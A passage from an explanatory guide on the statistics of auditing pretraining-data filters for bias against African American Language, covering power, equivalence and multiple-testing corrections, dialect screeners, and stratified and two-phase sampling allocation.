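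An auditor with 50 acceptable AAL texts would usually find no significant difference even if the filter wrongly removed AAL text at twice the rate of other text, because the power is only 22%. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the error rates are equal. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that reducing the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely but does not make the groups any more equal.

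Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, encountered this problem when they audited a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos. It wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless clips whose language the software could not identify (16.7%) and four of 46 harmless English clips (8.7%). Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.59, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise in 59% of such samples if the true rates were equal. But the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a true gap of the observed size. For an 80% chance, the classifier would have had to flag 45% to 50% of the harmless clips with no identified language. Subasi and Chudziak left open whether the gap was real. They did find a significant difference in how much of each clip's text remained after a limit on text length, a measure that used all the clips and needed no labels. The median was 57% for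 Vietnamese clips and 76% for English ones, although this does not show that the classifier makes more errors on Vietnamese.

Some published methods ignore this distinction. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. Under that rule, a developer could improve the chance of certification by collecting less data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) makes the sounder recommendation to describe a group without a significant result as unresolved, and to publish the group's size, interval and smallest detectable difference. In its simulations, the same 15-point gap was significant in about 9% of runs when the group had five relevant cases and in about 95% when it had 120.

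To support a claim of equal treatment, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the rates differ by more than a margin chosen in advance, and the data must rule this out. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is below the upper margin and the other whether it is above the lower margin, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.)

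Suppose the margin is 2 points either way and the false positive rate on other text is known to be 5%. Both audits in this table find a slightly higher rate on AAL, but neither difference is significant.

| Acceptable AAL texts | Wrongly removed | 90% Wilson interval for the AAL rate | Difference from 5% | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (6%) | 2.4% to 14.1% | −2.6 to +9.1 points | Unresolved |
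| 2,000 | 110 (5.5%) | 4.7% to 6.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 points | Yes |

Only the larger audit supports a claim of near-equal treatment. If both true rates are 5%, the auditor needs about 1,020 acceptable AAL texts for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 points, even with unlimited other text. To show only that the filter is not more than 2 points harsher on AAL, the auditor can run the upper test alone (a non-inferiority test) with about 735. The auditor must fix the margin before anyone sees the results, since almost any audit can demonstrate equivalence within a wide enough margin.

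### Testing many communities

Each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. If a filter treats ten communities exactly like everyone else and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each group of patients with all the others. An auditor who tests both error rates needs the correction even for a single community. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests each error rate at 2.5% for this reason.

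Stricter significance levels require more texts. In the comparison of 5% and 10% error rates with unlimited other text, testing both types of error raises the required number of acceptable AAL texts from 283 to 343. Testing one type of error in ten communities raises it to 480 per community. The auditor should therefore decide how many tests to run before calculating the sample size.

Two other corrections lose less power. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm as Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/*k* (where *k* is the number of tests), the next with 5%/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below 5%. The auditor compares the *i*-th smallest p-value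 with *i* × 5%/*k*, finds the largest *i* that passes, and treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

Suppose tests of four communities give p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first result is significant, because the cut-off for every test is 0.0125. With Holm's method, the second is also significant, because its cut-off rises to 0.0167. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the third is significant as well, because its cut-off is 0.0375. Subasi and Chudziak used Holm's method, and Roy and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits an audit that will publicly claim that a filter errs more often on a named community. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable when the aim is to select communities for a larger follow-up audit.

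These corrections fail if the auditor counts only the reported tests. An auditor might sort texts by a classifier's estimated probability of AAL and try every possible cut-off until the error rates on either side differ significantly. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) replaces such a search with a single test. Applied to acceptable texts, the test would go through them in order of AAL probability and track the difference between the number wrongly removed so far and the number predicted by the overall rate. The auditor compares the largest difference with the distribution expected when errors are unrelated to the ordering. That distribution accounts for the search over all cut-offs, so the false alarm rate stays near 5%.

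## How can an audit find a community's texts when nobody has labelled them?

To oversample documents that are likely to be in AAL, the auditor must first divide the whole sampling frame into strata. This requires a signal for every document, including the hundreds of millions that nobody will read. Web pages carry no dialect labels, so the auditor has to compute a substitute. Some substitutes depend on the form of a text, others on its topic or author.

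| Signal | What it measures | AAL texts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic-alignment model | Word choice, which mixes form with topic | Texts made up mostly of words that all varieties share |
| Detector of grammatical features | Form | Texts without the listed features |
| Source domain | Place of publication, and often topic | Writing on general-purpose or little-known sites |
| Author's self-description | Identity, as the author states it | Texts by authors who do not describe themselves |
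| Keywords | Particular words, and often topic | Everything without those words |
| Embedding distance | Mostly topic | Texts on subjects absent from the examples |
| Language-model screener | Whatever the prompt defines, usually form | Lightly marked texts, depending on the prompt |

A dialect audit examines linguistic form, and a writer's racial identity is a poor proxy for that because many African Americans do not use AAL and some AAL speakers are not African American.

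### A model trained on tweets and census data

Dodge and Deas both produced their C4 figures with the dialect classifier from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Blodgett and her colleagues collected 59.2 million tweets with locations attached, sent in 2013 by 2.8 million people in the United States. For each tweet they looked up the census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded the shares of its residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Averaging these shares over a person's tweets gave a rough profile of the neighbourhoods that person tweeted from.

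The model contains four lists of word probabilities, called topics, one for each demographic group. Fitting it means assigning every word of every tweet to a topic, again and again, until the topics settle. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the chance that a word *w* goes to topic *k* is proportional to

(share of topic *k* that consists of *w*) × (*N*ₖ + 10 × *π*ₖ),

where *N*ₖ is the number of other words in the tweet currently assigned to topic *k*, and *π*ₖ is that group's share in the author's profile. The neighbourhood therefore counts for as much as ten words, which is about the length of an average tweet. The tweet's own words can still outweigh it, so a tweet in standard English from a mostly Black neighbourhood can end up largely in another topic.

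A web page has no such profile, so its words alone determine its AAL score. This score is the estimated share of the page's words that belong to the topic fitted to Black neighbourhoods. It is not the probability that the page is in AAL, although researchers often read it that way.

The model did well on Twitter. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 respellings that reflect AAL pronunciation, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", and 30 of them fitted the topic. Habitual "be", which marks a regular activity ("they be working late"), was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high AAL scores as in tweets by users with high White-aligned scores. But the model ignores word order, so it cannot directly recognise a grammatical construction, especially one formed by leaving a word out.

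### How the model performs on web pages

Deas and colleagues asked AAL speakers whether C4 documents with different scores contained AAL features. The last column is the number of documents multiplied by the share that the speakers confirmed had these features.

| AAL score | Documents in C4 | Judged to contain AAL features | Implied number of AAL texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,700 |
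| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,700 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,600 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |

Documents with higher scores were less likely to be in AAL. The top and bottom bands each contained about a tenth of the 1,054 judged texts, enough that the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Such lists probably rank near the top because the model gives lower scores to text with many words that every variety of English uses. Ordinary AAL prose is full of these words, but a list of rappers contains hardly any. Even on Twitter, Blodgett and colleagues found that three AAL constructions were most frequent at scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and became rarer above that. They suspected that the highest-scoring tweets were too short to contain these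 constructions.

Many earlier studies count a text as AAL only if it scores at least 0.8. In C4, that rule would leave 1,042 documents, about 310 of them in AAL, and discard almost 99% of the AAL texts that score above 0.5. A lower threshold is clearly better for an audit, but its precision is unknown. AAL was the most probable variety for 280,604 C4 documents, and the annotators judged none of the roughly 220,000 that scored below 0.5. In the example corpus, 40% of all flagged documents are assumed to be in AAL. An auditor with real data would have to check that percentage by reading some of the low-scoring documents too.

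Some texts with AAL features come from outside the AAL-speaking community. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human. Others were posts by companies imitating AAL. About 12% of the flagged documents shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip-hop lyrics. Some texts were in other varieties with similar features, such as Hawaiian Creole.

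The auditor has to decide whether lyrics, imitations and machine-written text count as the community's writing. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of measurement with AI in economics, separates defining a concept in this way from observing it at scale. A screener can help only with observation. The auditor should settle the definition first, and the people who read the sampled documents should apply it regardless of the screener's score.

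### Detecting grammar

Grammatical features are closer to what linguists mean by a dialect. *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties* (Masis, Neal and colleagues, 2022) trains detectors for these features using contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical sentences with and without a feature. Its AAL model covers 17 features, including habitual "be", the omission of "is" or "are", and multiple negation.

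*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested this model on 100 short passages from recorded interviews with AAL speakers. A linguist marked five features in them. The table gives three detectors' average precision (the share of detections that were right) and recall (the share of real instances that the detector found). The language models used prompts that they had generated themselves.

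| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Masis and colleagues' model | 78% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 75% |

The two language models are small and date from 2025, so current models may well do better. But even a perfect detector of the five features would have missed 37 of the 100 passages, which contained none of them although all the interviewees spoke AAL. Written AAL may contain even fewer of these features, because many speakers avoid dialect grammar when they write formally.

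Relying on a single feature is much worse. According to *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), habitual "be" occurs about 30 times per 10,000 sentences in the same collection of interviews. If it were spread evenly, a 50-sentence text would have only a 14% chance of containing it.

Grammar also produces false matches, because dialects share features. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), which developed detectors for 22 features of Indian English, notes that many of them occur in other dialects too. Precision would also be far lower on a web corpus than in the interviews, where each feature appeared in 11 to 30 of the 100 passages. In the example corpus, if a detector flagged all 520 AAL documents per million and only 1% of the others, about one in twenty of its flags would be correct. That precision is poor for classification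 but quite good for screening, because the flagged stratum would be almost 100 times as rich in AAL as the corpus.

Cost limits where the auditor can use a language model. De Timmerman and colleagues queried each model five times for each of five features, or 25 times per passage. An auditor could use one prompt per document instead, but even that would be expensive for hundreds of millions of documents.

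### Signals about the source, the author or the topic

Source domains are easy to extract, and lists of outlets are a natural starting point for finding political communities' texts, but they work less well for AAL. Deas and colleagues looked up the web addresses of flagged C4 documents in a directory of 99,015 popular sites and could match only 5% of the documents. Most of the matches came from entertainment sites, so a sample drawn from known domains would be mostly music. Server location is also a poor guide to who is writing. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 has only 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, even though India has tens of millions of English speakers.

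*AboutMe* (2024) uses website authors' self-descriptions to study what pretraining filters remove. This avoids guessing an author's identity from the text, a practice that Dodge and colleagues consider infeasible and ethically questionable. For a dialect audit, however, self-descriptions select texts by the author's identity rather than by dialect. They would include a Black lawyer's website in standard English and miss an anonymous forum post in AAL.

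Keywords can identify texts by form, as "talmbout" does, or by topic, as a rapper's name does. Before building their model, Blodgett and colleagues tried collecting tweets from people who used any of 100 words strongly associated with the community in at least a fifth of their messages. This produced 2.3 million tweets but missed people who used such language only occasionally, and the cut-offs were arbitrary.

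An auditor could also search for the nearest neighbours of known AAL texts using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. This seems more flexible, but similarity may follow content more than dialect. Kim and colleagues compared harmful prompts using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that links text and images. Average similarity was 0.81 between a standard English prompt and its AAL rewrite, but 0.41 between two different standard English prompts about the same type of harm. A search would therefore probably return standard English on the same subject before AAL on another. Other embeddings might behave differently, which the auditor can test with a few rewritten texts.

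The signals miss different texts, so combining several usually makes sense. The auditor might flag a document if either the word model or a grammar detector responds to it, and put documents that trigger both in a separate stratum.

### Why the easiest texts to find are not typical

A screener finds strongly marked texts more easily than lightly marked ones. If the filter also makes more mistakes on strongly marked texts, the error rate among the texts found will be higher than the rate across all the community's texts. The table shows how this could happen in the example corpus if 30% of AAL documents should be removed, and the filter wrongly removes 16% of acceptable AAL documents with strong marking and 2.5% of those with light marking.

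| Acceptable AAL documents, per ten million in the corpus | Flagged by the screener | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly marked | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Lightly marked | 440 | 1,200 | 1,640 |
| Total | 2,240 | 1,400 | 3,640 |
| Wrongly removed | 299 | 62 | 361 |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 4.4% | 9.9% |

An auditor who studied only flagged documents would report a false positive rate of 13.3%, when the true rate is 9.9%. If the rate on other text were 5%, the auditor would report a gap of 8.3 points instead of 4.9. Labelling more flagged documents would reduce the sampling error but would not remove this bias.

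The screener and the filter may even rely on the same words. Some of the spellings that Blodgett and colleagues' model associates most strongly with Black neighbourhoods are disguised profanities, which a toxicity filter may also penalise. If an auditor searches for AAL using only words on a filter's blocklist, the filter will have removed every document in the sample.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) is an example of selection by markedness. It compared 10,000 tweets with AAL scores above 0.8 with 10,000 that had equally high White-aligned scores. A widely used toxicity classifier gave the AAL group an average score of 0.28 and the other group 0.15. The study also reported false positive rates, which assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Ghimire acknowledges that some may have been toxic and that the dialect labels used to test the classifier came from another model. The results also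 provide little information about AAL tweets with lower scores. A high score did not guarantee much dialect either, since one of the sample tweets consisted entirely of "Smh", a common internet abbreviation for "shaking my head".

Using the screener's flag as the dialect label adds another bias. In the example, 60% of flagged documents are not in AAL. If 95% of those are acceptable and the filter wrongly removes 5% of the acceptable ones, the rate for all flagged documents is 7.8%, below the true AAL rate of 9.9%. Here the false matches more than offset the effect of markedness, but with other numbers both biases could push the estimate in the same direction.

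### Documents with no chance of selection

Weighting can correct for uneven sampling, but only among documents that could have entered the sample. A document's weight is one divided by its inclusion probability. If the auditor samples only documents that contain certain keywords, every other document has an inclusion probability of zero, so its weight is undefined and no sampled document represents it.

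The same is true of any screener that the auditor uses as a gate. In the example corpus, sampling only flagged documents would exclude about 200 of every 520 AAL documents. The auditor could still report an error rate, but would have to describe it as the rate for flagged AAL text. To apply that rate to all AAL text, the auditor would have to assume that the filter treats flagged and unflagged AAL alike, and the sample contains no evidence about that.

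The remedy is to give every document some chance of selection, however small. A random sample from the unflagged stratum shows how much AAL the screener misses and how the filter treats those missed texts.

### Screening many documents and labelling a few

This approach is called two-phase sampling. The auditor first applies a cheap measurement to a large sample, then uses the results to select a smaller sample for people to label. A document's inclusion probability is the product of its selection probabilities in the two phases.

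Suppose the corpus has 400 million documents and the auditor can screen a random ten million of them, so each document has a 1 in 40 chance of being selected in this first phase. The screen flags about 8,000 of the ten million. The auditor then has people read 2,000 of the flagged documents and 20,000 of the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Documents screened | 8,000 | 9,992,000 |
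| Documents read | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/40 × 1/4 = 1/160 | 1/40 × 1/500 = 1/20,000 |
| Expected AAL texts | 800 | 4 |

If the screener needs little enough compute to run on the entire corpus, the first phase covers every document and the design becomes ordinary stratified sampling. The auditor can also add a phase. For instance, the auditor could score every document with a word model, run a language model on the flagged documents and a random selection of the rest, and have people read a sample from each resulting group.

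Documents must be selected at random, with known probabilities, in both phases. Readers decide whether each selected document is in AAL and whether the filter should have removed it. Because the readers determine which documents count as AAL, a weak screener makes the audit less efficient but does not bias it. Dell and Rambachan argue more generally that a suitably designed validation sample supports valid conclusions even if an AI's predictions are arbitrarily biased, because the errors can be measured in the sample. Without a random sample, the conclusions depend on assumptions about how the AI errs.

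The example is weakest in the unflagged stratum, where 20,000 readings yield only about four AAL texts. A screener with better recall would help by moving more AAL texts into the flagged stratum.

### Rewriting texts instead of finding them

Some researchers avoid the search by rewriting standard English texts in AAL. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) built 35 pairs of texts this way, 15 of short self-introductions and 20 of angry or confrontational messages, applying nine AAL features wherever the grammar allowed. Since the two texts in a pair have the same content, a difference in how a filter treats them should come from their form.

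That inference holds only if the filter isn't just reacting to unfamiliar text. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to their standard English prompts until the embeddings had shifted as far as those of the AAL versions. The typing errors changed one filter's false positive rate by only 0.03 percentage points on average, while AAL raised it by 16.8. The effect of dialect is harder to isolate in natural texts, because AAL and standard English web pages also differ in topic, source and length.

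Paired texts cannot show how often a filter errs on the AAL in a corpus. That rate depends on which AAL documents the corpus contains, what they are about and how strongly marked they are, whereas the researcher chooses all of this in paired texts. Rewrites that use every applicable feature are probably more marked than natural AAL, since only 22 of the 100 interview passages that De Timmerman and colleagues studied contained more than one of their five features. Rewrites can also understate an effect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting reasoning problems in AAL lowered language models' performance much less when fixed rules produced the rewrites than when people wrote them. Kim and colleagues do not claim that their results represent any speech community.

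## How should the labelling budget be divided among strata?

The best division depends on which error rate the auditor wants to estimate. An allocation that measures the filter's overall error rate precisely gives almost no information about its error rate on AAL text.

### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Let *W*ₕ be the share of the corpus in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ the number of labels the stratum receives, and *S*ₕ the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *r*, the standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)). The auditor estimates the rate in each stratum and averages the results, weighting each by *W*ₕ. The variance of this overall rate is the sum of *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ²/*n*ₕ across the strata. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compare three ways of dividing the labels:

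- Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to *W*ₕ, so the sample mirrors the corpus.
- Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number.
- Neyman allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to *W*ₕ × *S*ₕ, which minimises the variance of the overall rate.

When the strata are large, proportional allocation is never less precise than a simple random sample, but equal allocation can be, because it may assign many labels to strata that barely affect the overall rate.

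The Neyman principle also works for other quantities if the auditor replaces *W*ₕ with the stratum's weight in that quantity. For the difference between two communities' rates, the budget is split in proportion to *S*ₕ alone, as described earlier, because both rates have equal weight in the difference regardless of community size.

Suppose for a moment that every document in the example corpus carried a correct dialect label. Suppose also that all documents were acceptable, and that the filter removed 10% of those in AAL and 5% of the rest. With 10,000 labels, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

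| Allocation | AAL texts | Other texts | Overall rate | AAL rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 | 9,995 | 0.22 | 13 | 13 |
| Neyman, for the overall rate | 7 | 9,993 | 0.22 | 11 | 11 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Neyman, for the difference | 5,792 | 4,208 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Proportional allocation suits an audit of the overall rate, and Neyman allocation barely improves on it here. Equal allocation is close to ideal for estimating the rate in each community or the difference between communities, and it makes the estimate of the overall rate only a little less precise.

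Real corpora have no such labels. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) describes sampling a subpopulation as relatively straightforward when the frame identifies its members, and as a major challenge when it does not. A screener gives the auditor partial information about which texts are in AAL, by separating a stratum that is rich in AAL from one that contains very little.

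### The square-root rule

Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, worked out the best allocation for this situation. Let *P*ₕ be the community's prevalence in stratum *h*, *P* its prevalence in the whole corpus, and *A*ₕ the share of the community's texts that lie in the stratum. Reading *n*ₕ documents there yields about *n*ₕ*P*ₕ community texts. If the outcome has the same variance, *S*², among the community's texts in every stratum, the variance of the community-wide rate is approximately

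*S*² × the sum of *A*ₕ² / (*n*ₕ*P*ₕ).

Since *A*ₕ equals *W*ₕ*P*ₕ/*P*, each term in the sum is *W*ₕ²*P*ₕ/(*P*²*n*ₕ). For a fixed total number of labels, the sum is smallest when

*n*ₕ is proportional to *W*ₕ × √*P*ₕ.

*W*ₕ already accounts for a stratum's size, so the auditor should sample each stratum at a rate proportional to the square root of the prevalence of the community's texts in it. If that prevalence is 100 times as high in one stratum as in another, the auditor should sample the first at 10 times the rate of the second.

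In the example corpus, 40% of flagged documents are in AAL, compared with 0.02% of the rest. This is a 2,000-fold difference, so the auditor samples flagged documents at about 45 times the rate of the others. The table compares this allocation with two alternatives that also use 10,000 labels. The effective sample size is the number of AAL texts that would give the same precision if drawn at random from all AAL texts in the corpus.

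| Allocation | Flagged documents read | Others read | AAL texts, flagged | AAL texts, others | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8 | 9,992 | 3 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Square root | 346 | 9,654 | 138 | 1.9 | 13 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 7 |

With the square-root rule, the auditor reads about 140 AAL texts, but the effective sample size is only 13. The unflagged stratum holds 38% of the community's texts but supplies only about two of the 140. The flagged and unflagged strata contribute 0.616²/138 + 0.384²/1.93 ≈ 0.003 + 0.076 to the variance (in units of *S*²), and the effective sample size is one divided by this sum. Almost all the variance comes from the unflagged stratum. Even if the auditor used all 10,000 labels on unflagged documents, they would yield only about two AAL texts, so no allocation can raise the effective sample size above 13.5.

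The even split finds far more AAL texts but does worse, because a single text then represents 38% of the community. Both figures are optimistic in practice, because the auditor would find no unflagged AAL text in 37% of audits with an even split and 14% with the square-root rule, and would then have no data on those texts.

Oversampling the flagged stratum gives a precise error rate for the AAL texts that the screener finds, but leaves the community-wide rate very uncertain. The even split would supply about 1,400 acceptable AAL texts from the flagged stratum, enough to estimate the false positive rate on flagged AAL to within about 1.8 percentage points. For the community-wide rate, the effective sample is only 13 AAL texts, or about nine acceptable ones if 70% are acceptable. An observed false positive rate of 10% would then have a Wilson interval from about 2% to 42%.

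A precise rate for flagged AAL alone costs little to estimate. To tell a rate of 10% from 5% with 2,000 comparison texts, the auditor needs 306 acceptable AAL texts, which about 1,100 flagged documents would supply. Reading about 3,200 documents, including the comparison texts, would cost $2,400 at the wage and reading speed assumed earlier, compared with about $580,000 for a simple random sample.

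### How much can the screener miss?

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.02% prevalence among unflagged documents. The table repeats the square-root calculation for other values.

| AAL among unflagged documents | AAL texts the screener misses | AAL texts in 10,000 random documents | Labels sent to the flagged stratum | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3% | 3.3 | 1,380 | 81 |
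| 0.005% | 14% | 3.7 | 668 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 4.2 | 482 | 16 |
| 0.02% | 38% | 5.2 | 346 | 13 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 8.2 | 221 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 76% | 13.2 | 158 | 17 |

The effective sample size grows quickly only when the screener misses very little AAL text. It also rises slightly at the bottom of the table, but only because AAL is more common there and even a random sample finds more of it. The top two figures are theoretical, since most audits under those conditions would find no AAL text among the unflagged documents.

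Kalton and Anderson's tables show the same pattern. They consider a rare population that makes up 5% of the whole, and a stratum of the same size that can be oversampled. If the stratum contains half of the rare population, the best allocation reduces the variance by only 28% compared with proportional allocation. The reduction is 60% if it contains four-fifths of the rare population, and 95% if it contains all of it. They conclude that oversampling brings large gains only when the oversampled strata are rich in the rare population and contain most of it.

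They also cite a rule of thumb from the statistician W. Edwards Deming for when cheap screening followed by an expensive measurement is economical. The rare population's prevalence among those the screener rejects should be less than a quarter of its overall prevalence. In the example corpus, that limit is 0.013%, and the screener does not meet it.

An auditor must read many documents to check a screener against such a limit. If the auditor reads 10,000 unflagged documents and finds no AAL, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its prevalence among unflagged documents. At that prevalence, the screener would miss nearly half of all AAL texts. Showing that the prevalence is below 0.001% would require reading 300,000 unflagged documents and again finding none.

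Adding intermediate strata is more practical. Suppose a second screener, perhaps a language model, selects unflagged documents amounting to 1% of the corpus, and these contain 150 of every 200 AAL texts that the first screener missed. The square-root rule now assigns 577 labels to the flagged stratum, 1,398 to the intermediate one and 8,025 to the remainder. The effective sample size rises from 13 to about 35. The remainder is still a problem because it holds a tenth of the AAL texts, and labelling 8,025 documents there would usually turn up none of them.

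The auditor could instead spend nearly all the labels on the two richer strata and report a rate for the 90% of AAL texts in them. This would raise the effective sample size to more than 700. Kalton and Anderson accept such a cut-off when the excluded share is small and its members are not too different from the others. If the filter's false positive rate were 6 points lower on the excluded tenth, the reported rate would be about 0.6 points too high for AAL as a whole, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points. With the same gap, excluding the 38% of AAL texts that the original screener misses would bias the rate by about 2.3 points. A modest sample from the remainder is still worthwhile, because finding even two or three AAL texts there would mean that the screeners miss far more than the auditor assumed.

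A screener that produces a score can also set a separate sampling rate for each document. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. It samples each post in proportion to

views × (risk score^γ + ε).

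The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, and γ controls how strongly the system favours risky posts. If the scores were accurate probabilities, a γ of 0.5 would roughly match the square-root rule. Pinterest sets γ to 1. Dobi and colleagues advise raising γ to find more violations only while the effective sample size stays above a preset minimum. In their simulations, the trade-off was reasonable for γ between 0.5 and 2 and became much worse above that.

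### When screening costs less than labelling

So far, every label has cost the same. But an annotator who sees that a document is not in AAL can often stop there, whereas an AAL document also needs a judgement about whether the filter should remove it. Let *c* be the cost of fully labelling a community text divided by the cost of rejecting any other text. Kalton and Anderson's result for two strata gives the best ratio *k* between the sampling rate in stratum 1 and that in stratum 2:

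*k*² = *P*₁[(*c* − 1)(*P* − *W*₁*P*₁) + (1 − *W*₁)] / ((*P* − *W*₁*P*₁)[(*c* − 1)*P*₁ + 1]).

Since *P* − *W*₁*P*₁ equals (1 − *W*₁)*P*₂, this simplifies to a rule for each stratum, which Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, apply to any number of strata:

sampling rate is proportional to √(*P*ₕ / (1 + (*c* − 1)*P*ₕ)).

The denominator is the average cost of a sampled document in the stratum, expressed as a multiple of the cost of rejecting one document. Documents in rich strata cost more on average, so the auditor oversamples those strata less. When *c* is 1, the formula reduces to the square-root rule.

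The effect of *c* can be large when the population is only moderately rare. In one of Kalton and Anderson's cases, the rare population is 5% of the whole, and a stratum containing a tenth of all people has a prevalence of 40%. Raising *c* from 1 to 10 lowers the best oversampling ratio from 6.0 to 2.9 and the variance reduction from 50% to 24%. In the dialect example, the ratio falls from 45 to 21, but the variance reduction falls only from 59% to 56%. This is because nearly all the documents read are not in AAL, so nearly all the budget is spent on rejecting them whatever *c* is.

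Kalton and Chen found the same contrast when they grouped American census blocks by racial make-up. For Black people, about an eighth of the population, oversampling the blocks where they were most concentrated cut the variance by 43.7% when *c* was 1 but by 5.7% when it was 20. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, who were under 1% of the population, the reduction shrank much less, from 44.7% to 25.9%.

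### Imperfect lists in household surveys

Survey organisations have long used lists that resemble a dialect screener. Commercial firms add guesses about residents to lists of home addresses, and the survey oversamples addresses likely to contain the group of interest. Roth, Caporaso and DeMatteis (2022), in *Variables appended to ABS frames*, compared 14 such guesses with answers from two large American surveys. They considered a guess useful if oversampling by at least 1.5 times raised the group's effective sample size by more than 10% while keeping the design effect for the whole population below 1.1. Only three met both criteria: Hispanic origin, Hispanic surname, and the presence of someone aged 65 or over.

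Even the Hispanic-origin flag missed 52% of Hispanic households, according to the counts underlying the paper. The paper's text misdescribes 72%, the share of flagged households that were Hispanic, as the share of Hispanic households that the vendor flagged. The square-root rule gives an oversampling ratio of 3.2, which would increase the number of Hispanic households in a sample of fixed size by about 74% but the effective sample size by only 26%.

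Barron, Davern and colleagues (2015), in *Using Auxiliary Sample Frame Information for Optimum Sampling of Rare Populations*, used a list of households thought to contain young children to allocate the sample for a national immunisation survey. For the same precision, the best allocation needed a smaller total sample but more interviews with eligible families, and could cut costs by more than 10%. A dialect auditor should likewise expect to read more AAL texts than a random sample of equal precision would contain.

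Oversampling for several communities at once can also leave some of them with little benefit. According to *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand*, uneven sampling reduced the variance of statistics for Māori by about 19% and for Pacific people by 26%, but for Asian people by only 4%. Areas with many Māori residents tended to have few Asian residents, so oversampling for one group nearly cancelled the oversampling for the other. Auditors studying several dialects should calculate the effective sample size for each one before settling on a design.

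### Crossing dialect with the filter's decision

The auditor knows the filter's decision on every document before anyone reads the document, and can use these decisions to split each dialect stratum into removed and kept documents. This helps because false positives can occur only among removed documents. The table shows this split for the flagged stratum of the example corpus, using the earlier error rates and assuming that the filter misses 20% of the documents it should remove.

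| Per ten million documents in the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged documents | 1,487 | 6,513 |
| Of which acceptable and in AAL | 299 | 1,941 |

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labels for this stratum. A random sample would include about 37 wrongly removed AAL texts and give a standard error of 2.0 points on the false positive rate for flagged AAL (13.3%, as before). Labelling 500 removed and 500 kept documents instead would find about 100 such texts and lower the standard error to 1.3 points. A random sample would need about 2,400 labels to reach the same standard error.

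The raw counts from the crossed design overstate how often acceptable AAL texts are wrongly removed. The rate in the sample would be about 40%, but weighting the documents recovers the true rate of 13.3%.

However, crossing raises the standard error of the false negative rate from 3.7 to 4.2 points, because false negatives occur only among kept documents and the auditor now reads fewer of those. If both rates matter, the auditor needs some way to tell which kept documents are most likely to be misclassified.

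### Building strata from scores

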